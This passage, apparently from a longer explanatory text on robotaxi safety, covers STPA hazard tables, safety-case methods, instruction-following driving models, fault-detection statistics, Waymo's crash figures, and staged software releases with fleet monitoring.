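York's page leaves the method open, but at least one established candidate exists. Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead of broken parts. It has four steps:

1. Decide which losses and dangerous states the analysis should prevent.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows what commands each part gives and what feedback it receives.
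3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe. A command can be missing when the situation calls for it, present when it should not be, mistimed or out of order, or too short or too long.
4. Trace each unsafe command to possible causes anywhere in the structure.

Take the planner's command to move off from a stop. The loss to prevent is an injury, and the dangerous state is a car too close to a person or another vehicle. An analyst might fill in the last two steps like this:

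| How the command is unsafe | Example | Cause in one component | Cause in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car stays on a level crossing as a train approaches | Perception reports a drifting plastic bag as an obstacle | The planner waits for remote advice about unknown obstacles, and remote assistance has a queue |
| Present when it should not be | The car sets off with a person lying against its bumper | The tracker drops objects that are too close for the sensors | The planner treats any space without a listed object as empty |
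| Too late | The car enters a gap in traffic that is already closing | The planner assumes that the car responds at once | On a slope, the brake controller holds the car for 0.8 seconds until the motor takes its weight |
| Out of order | The car sets off before a passenger has finished getting in | The door sensor reports "closed" when the latch first catches | The planner checks only the door message, not the seat sensor |
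| Too short | The car stops halfway across a junction | Emergency braking reacts to a pedestrian waiting on the far kerb | The planner chose a gap that was long enough only if the car kept moving |
| Too long | The car creeps forward for a better view until it blocks a cycle lane | A dirty camera makes perception report the view as still blocked | The planner's rule is to creep until the view is clear |

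Most of these parts could pass their own tests. The 0.8-second hold stops the car rolling backwards, and the gap the planner chose would be right on a flat road. But a vehicle approaching at 50 km/h covers 11 metres during the hold.

The analyst then turns each row into requirements. For the person at the bumper, the car as a whole must not move off until it has confirmed that the space ahead and underneath is clear. Perception must therefore mark any space it cannot observe as unknown, and the planner must treat unknown space as occupied. Either requirement would be useless without the other, so a team that analysed only its own component would be unlikely to write it.

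STPA gives no probabilities, so analysts can't use it to decide which row deserves the most money. It also depends on their imagination, and a real planner has many commands to consider in a huge number of situations. With an end-to-end network, analysts can still list the unsafe commands and trace causes to the network's boundaries with the brakes, the doors and the remote staff, but they can no longer trace a cause to perception or planning inside the network.

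The table is also useful after the car is on the road. Whenever engineers change the predictor, they should retest every row that lists prediction among its causes. A row about moving off beside a signalling school bus could have prompted such a test before Waymo's August 2025 release.

### Counterarguments in a safety case

A safety case can leave out interactions when it divides a claim about the whole car into claims about its parts. Suppose it argues that the car is acceptably safe because perception, the planner and the brakes are each safe, and it supports each of these three claims with test results. The conclusion follows only if the parts are also safe together, and the safety case contains no argument that they are. Assume-guarantee reasoning could supply that argument for parts with exact specifications, but a learned detector has no exact specification.

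Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes such gaps easier to see. Each step in the argument can have a side claim that states why the step is valid. Reviewers also add defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. The developers must either refute a defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk.

In an invented example, the claim is that the car stays stopped while a school bus signals, and the evidence is 10,000 simulated bus stops without a violation. One defeater is that another rule might make the car move. To refute it, engineers list every rule that can do so and test each one beside a signalling bus. A second defeater is that a later predictor might trigger one of those rules more often. Tests of the current software cannot refute this, so the developers have to record it as a risk and require the tests to be repeated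 whenever the predictor changes.

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Warwick, developed a framework for building such cases systematically for end-to-end driving. It divides the argument into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, and then into 15 stages of work. Each stage has claims about its people, tools, methods, materials and environment, plus a check on the evidence for each. That makes at least 150 smaller arguments, not counting defeaters, so the researchers keep them in spreadsheets and plan to generate the diagrams automatically.

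The researchers tried the framework on AV2.0, the end-to-end system of the British company Wayve, where one of them works. They published parts of three of the 15 worksheets, which cover requirements documents, testing staff and methods for monitoring deployed vehicles. In a typical row, the claim is that suitable people plan the tests. The evidence is the CVs of the test manager, project manager and head of quality assurance, and the check is a report that each is qualified.

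Such records are useful, but they describe the development process more than the car. None of the three published worksheets contains a worked defeater, the kind of explicit counterargument that is the main attraction of Assurance 2.0. The framework comes closest to addressing interactions in a stage where engineers resolve conflicts between requirements. That stage could have caught Waymo's two competing rules if somebody had written both down as requirements. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their checks on the evidence are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence.

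The trial shows that a team can fill in the template, but not that the template helps anyone find a dangerous interaction. A better test would use a system with known faults. Reviewers could build a safety case for a design like SafeDrive without seeing the failures that the search program found, then count how many of those failures their defeaters covered.

### Cars that take spoken or written instructions

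Some newer driving models accept instructions in ordinary language, which adds another source of conflict. These vision-language-action models take in images and words and produce driving commands, often with an explanation. The instruction "reverse" is safe in an empty car park but dangerous when a child is behind the car, so testing the language part alone can't show whether the car should obey.

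In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) offer two reusable arguments for cars driven by vision-language-action (VLA) models. One argues that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. The second is needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first, but would also ignore a passenger who saw smoke and asked it to pull over. Both arguments divide their claim by situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or waiting at an intersection. The researchers also extended the usual hazard analysis, which lists only what can go wrong, by adding "safe events" that describe what should happen when the car obeys a safe instruction.

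Yu and colleagues tried the patterns on one research model, SimLingo, which drives using camera images in the CARLA simulator. They produced a partial safety case, but made no new measurements of how often SimLingo refuses a dangerous instruction. Under the patterns, an instruction is either safe or dangerous in a given situation, but the situation can change while the car carries it out. "Overtake the lorry" may be safe when the passenger says it and dangerous three seconds later, when an oncoming car comes round the bend. A fuller case would need a claim that the car keeps checking an instruction after accepting it. The researchers leave ambiguous instructions and conflicts between different kinds of input for later work.

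### How many miles it takes to see a rare fault

Every argument of this kind leaves out something that nobody thought of, so manufacturers also rely on driving. If a fault appears on average once every N miles, the chance of seeing it at least once in m miles is

P = 1 − e^(−m/N)

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, when it occurs on average once every N miles, a company would need to drive m = N × ln 20 miles, or about 3N. Cruise estimated that its own fault would occur once every 10 to 100 million miles, so a company would need about 30 to 300 million miles to have the same chance of seeing a fault that rare.

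Waymo's fleet added about 50 million driverless miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that rate, it drives 30 million miles in about eight weeks and 300 million in about a year and a half, but the software will change during the longer period. If the company installed a new release every month, each release would drive about 17 million miles before the next one replaced it. That gives an 82% chance of seeing a fault that occurs on average once per 10 million miles, and a 16% chance for one that occurs once per 100 million.

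Starting again from zero after every release would be too pessimistic, because most of the car doesn't change. Suppose a share w of the earlier evidence survives each release. If each release drives M miles, the useful evidence adds up to

M + wM + w²M + … = M / (1 − w)

With M at 17 million, after many releases:

| Share of evidence that survives each release | Useful miles | Chance of having seen a fault that occurs once per 100 million miles |
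|---|---|---|
| None | 17 million | 16% |
| Half | 34 million | 29% |
| 90% | 170 million | 82% |

Even if 90% of the earlier miles still count after each release, the useful total will stay below 300 million miles however long the fleet drives at this pace. Only a bigger fleet or less frequent releases would raise that limit.

Nobody can measure w directly, and a single number is too crude to cover a whole car. An update to the predictor doesn't affect the evidence about tyre grip, but it may make almost all the evidence about school buses obsolete. A safety case could record which components each piece of evidence depends on, so that engineers know what to discard after a change.

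The formula also assumes that the miles driven include the conditions that trigger the fault, and that somebody notices it. Miles driven only on Saturday nights, for example, do not test how the vehicle behaves around school buses.

### Whether crash rates already include every interaction

There is a serious argument for paying less attention to this analysis. A crash counts whatever caused it, so a crash rate measured over enough miles reflects every interaction between parts, with remote staff and with other road users, including those no analyst would have imagined. Counting injuries also measures harm directly, without relying on a safety case that may be elegant but wrong.

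By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. This gap is too large to be explained by chance. Even if the cars' true average over that distance were as high as 9, a count of 3 or fewer would occur only about 2% of the time. There were also 82% fewer crashes with any injury, a difference of 841. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports a 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians.

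Waymo produced these figures itself, and estimating the crash rate for human drivers requires some judgement. Drivers don't report every minor crash to the police, so Waymo applies a 32% correction to human drivers' injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently found a similar result in July 2026, when it compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes that must be reported to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Clubic. Some critics reply that the average human-driven car is old and may lack automatic braking, so part of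 Waymo's advantage may come from newer equipment. This matters for judging the driving software, but much less for judging the risk to pedestrians.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injured far fewer people on these streets than human drivers would have. It also rules out some faults. For example, a fault that seriously injured someone every 10 million miles throughout that period would have caused about 27 serious-injury crashes, but there were about 3.

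The same count can't rule out a fault ten times rarer. Over 271 million miles, such a fault would cause two or three serious crashes, which could be among those Waymo has already counted. Even if it added three more, Waymo could still report a reduction of about 90%. A good average is therefore compatible with a fault like Cruise's, at the lower end of that fault's estimated rate. Clubic notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to give separate figures for fatal crashes.

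Crash statistics miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a collision. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus violations behind its recall, and crash statistics don't include an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late. In April 2026, Waymo's cars were driving into closed freeway lanes in Phoenix, and in May the company paused its freeway service because of construction zones. At the time of the pause, federal data contained no Phoenix incident related to freeway construction, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Koopman has argued that totals like Waymo's can serve as publicity that plays down such cases, as Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reported.

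A crash rate applies only to the places where the company measured it. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so its figures can't support a claim about freeways. The figures also cover only five areas, while Clubic reports that Waymo serves 15 cities. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, the flooded road that led to the April 2026 recall was in San Antonio, which is not one of the five areas.

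Some of the five areas have little data. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. If human drivers there have serious crashes at the average rate for all five areas, they would have about two over that distance, with about a one-in-six chance of having none. A record of no serious crashes in Atlanta would therefore prove very little by itself. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the Austin sample was probably small because public service there didn't open until 2025.

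The IIHS data end in 2024, before the school-bus fault and before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, so the independent evidence covers software that has since changed many times. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

Waymo's own totals are a better answer to this objection. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% when Waymo had analysed about 170 million miles, and it was still 82% at 220 million (Waymo, 2026, June update) and at 271 million. For the total to stay at 82%, the reduction over the latest 50 million miles must have been roughly 77% to 87%, assuming that the human crash rate stayed about the same. The cars probably ran several software releases over those miles, so the updates evidently did not ruin their ordinary driving.

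This works for injury crashes because they are fairly common. The figures imply one about every 1.5 million miles, which is 11 or 12 a month across the fleet, so a release that doubled the rate would probably stand out within a month or two. Serious crashes happen only about once every 90 million miles, so a release could double that rate and be replaced before one occurred.

Crash rates can show whether robotaxis have been safer than human drivers on average, but not that next month's release is free of rare faults. The company has to argue that from what changed in the release and what it tested.

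### Releasing and watching new software

A company can limit the harm from a bad release by installing it on a few cars first. With a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week, the chance of seeing a fault within a week depends on the stage:

| Cars with the new release | Miles in a week | Fault once per 100,000 miles | Fault once per 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (1%) | 40,000 | 33% | 0.4% |
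| 400 (10%) | 400,000 | 98% | 4% |
| 4,000 (all) | 4 million | Almost certain | 33% |

A staged release is good at catching common faults but poor at catching rare ones. It also reduces the damage a fault can do before engineers recognise it and withdraw the release. If that takes two weeks, the 40 cars with the new software would drive 80,000 miles in that time, compared with 8 million for the whole fleet. Engineers can also compare those 40 cars with the rest of the fleet, which drives in the same weather and traffic with the old software.

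The first cars to receive a change have to encounter the situations it could affect. If a new predictor's trial week falls in the school holidays, engineers learn nothing about how it handles school buses, however many miles it drives. A sensible condition for moving it to the next stage would be a minimum number of encounters with signalling buses. Some faults, such as the overloaded queue for remote help in the San Francisco blackout, won't appear until the last stage.

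Chen and colleagues list regression tests as one part of managing a change, along with assessing what the change could affect and updating the safety case. The assessment matters most for interactions because it determines which scenes engineers rerun. An STPA table can guide that choice.

The arithmetic for regression tests is similar to that for miles driven. If 3,000 varied scenes of one type all pass, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such scenes would fail. Simulating 3,000 scenes at bus stops takes little compute. But the confidence applies only to scenes like the simulated ones, and only if the tests run the new predictor itself.

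Companies have to monitor their cars on the road to catch problems that testing missed. Nolte and colleagues argue that developers can't foresee every situation, so evidence that a design assumption was wrong must trigger a new assessment and, in severe cases, allow the fleet to be grounded. Crashes are too rare to be the main signal, so a company can count how often the assumptions in its safety case fail, such as when a tracked pedestrian disappears within two metres of the car, or when one rule requires the car to stay while another requires it to move. UL 4600 calls such measures safety performance indicators.

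These events can be far more frequent than the harm they lead to. Suppose a conflict between two rules injures someone once every 10 million miles, and only one in 1,000 conflicts causes an injury. The conflict then occurs once every 10,000 miles. Forty cars driving about 1,000 miles each in their first week would record about four conflicts, with a 0.4% chance of an injury. If someone had listed the conflict as an event to count, engineers could withdraw the release before it hurt anyone.

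Before the release goes out, the company should set a limit on how many conflicts are acceptable, because afterwards the people deciding whether to stop the cars will also have to weigh the consequences of stopping the service.
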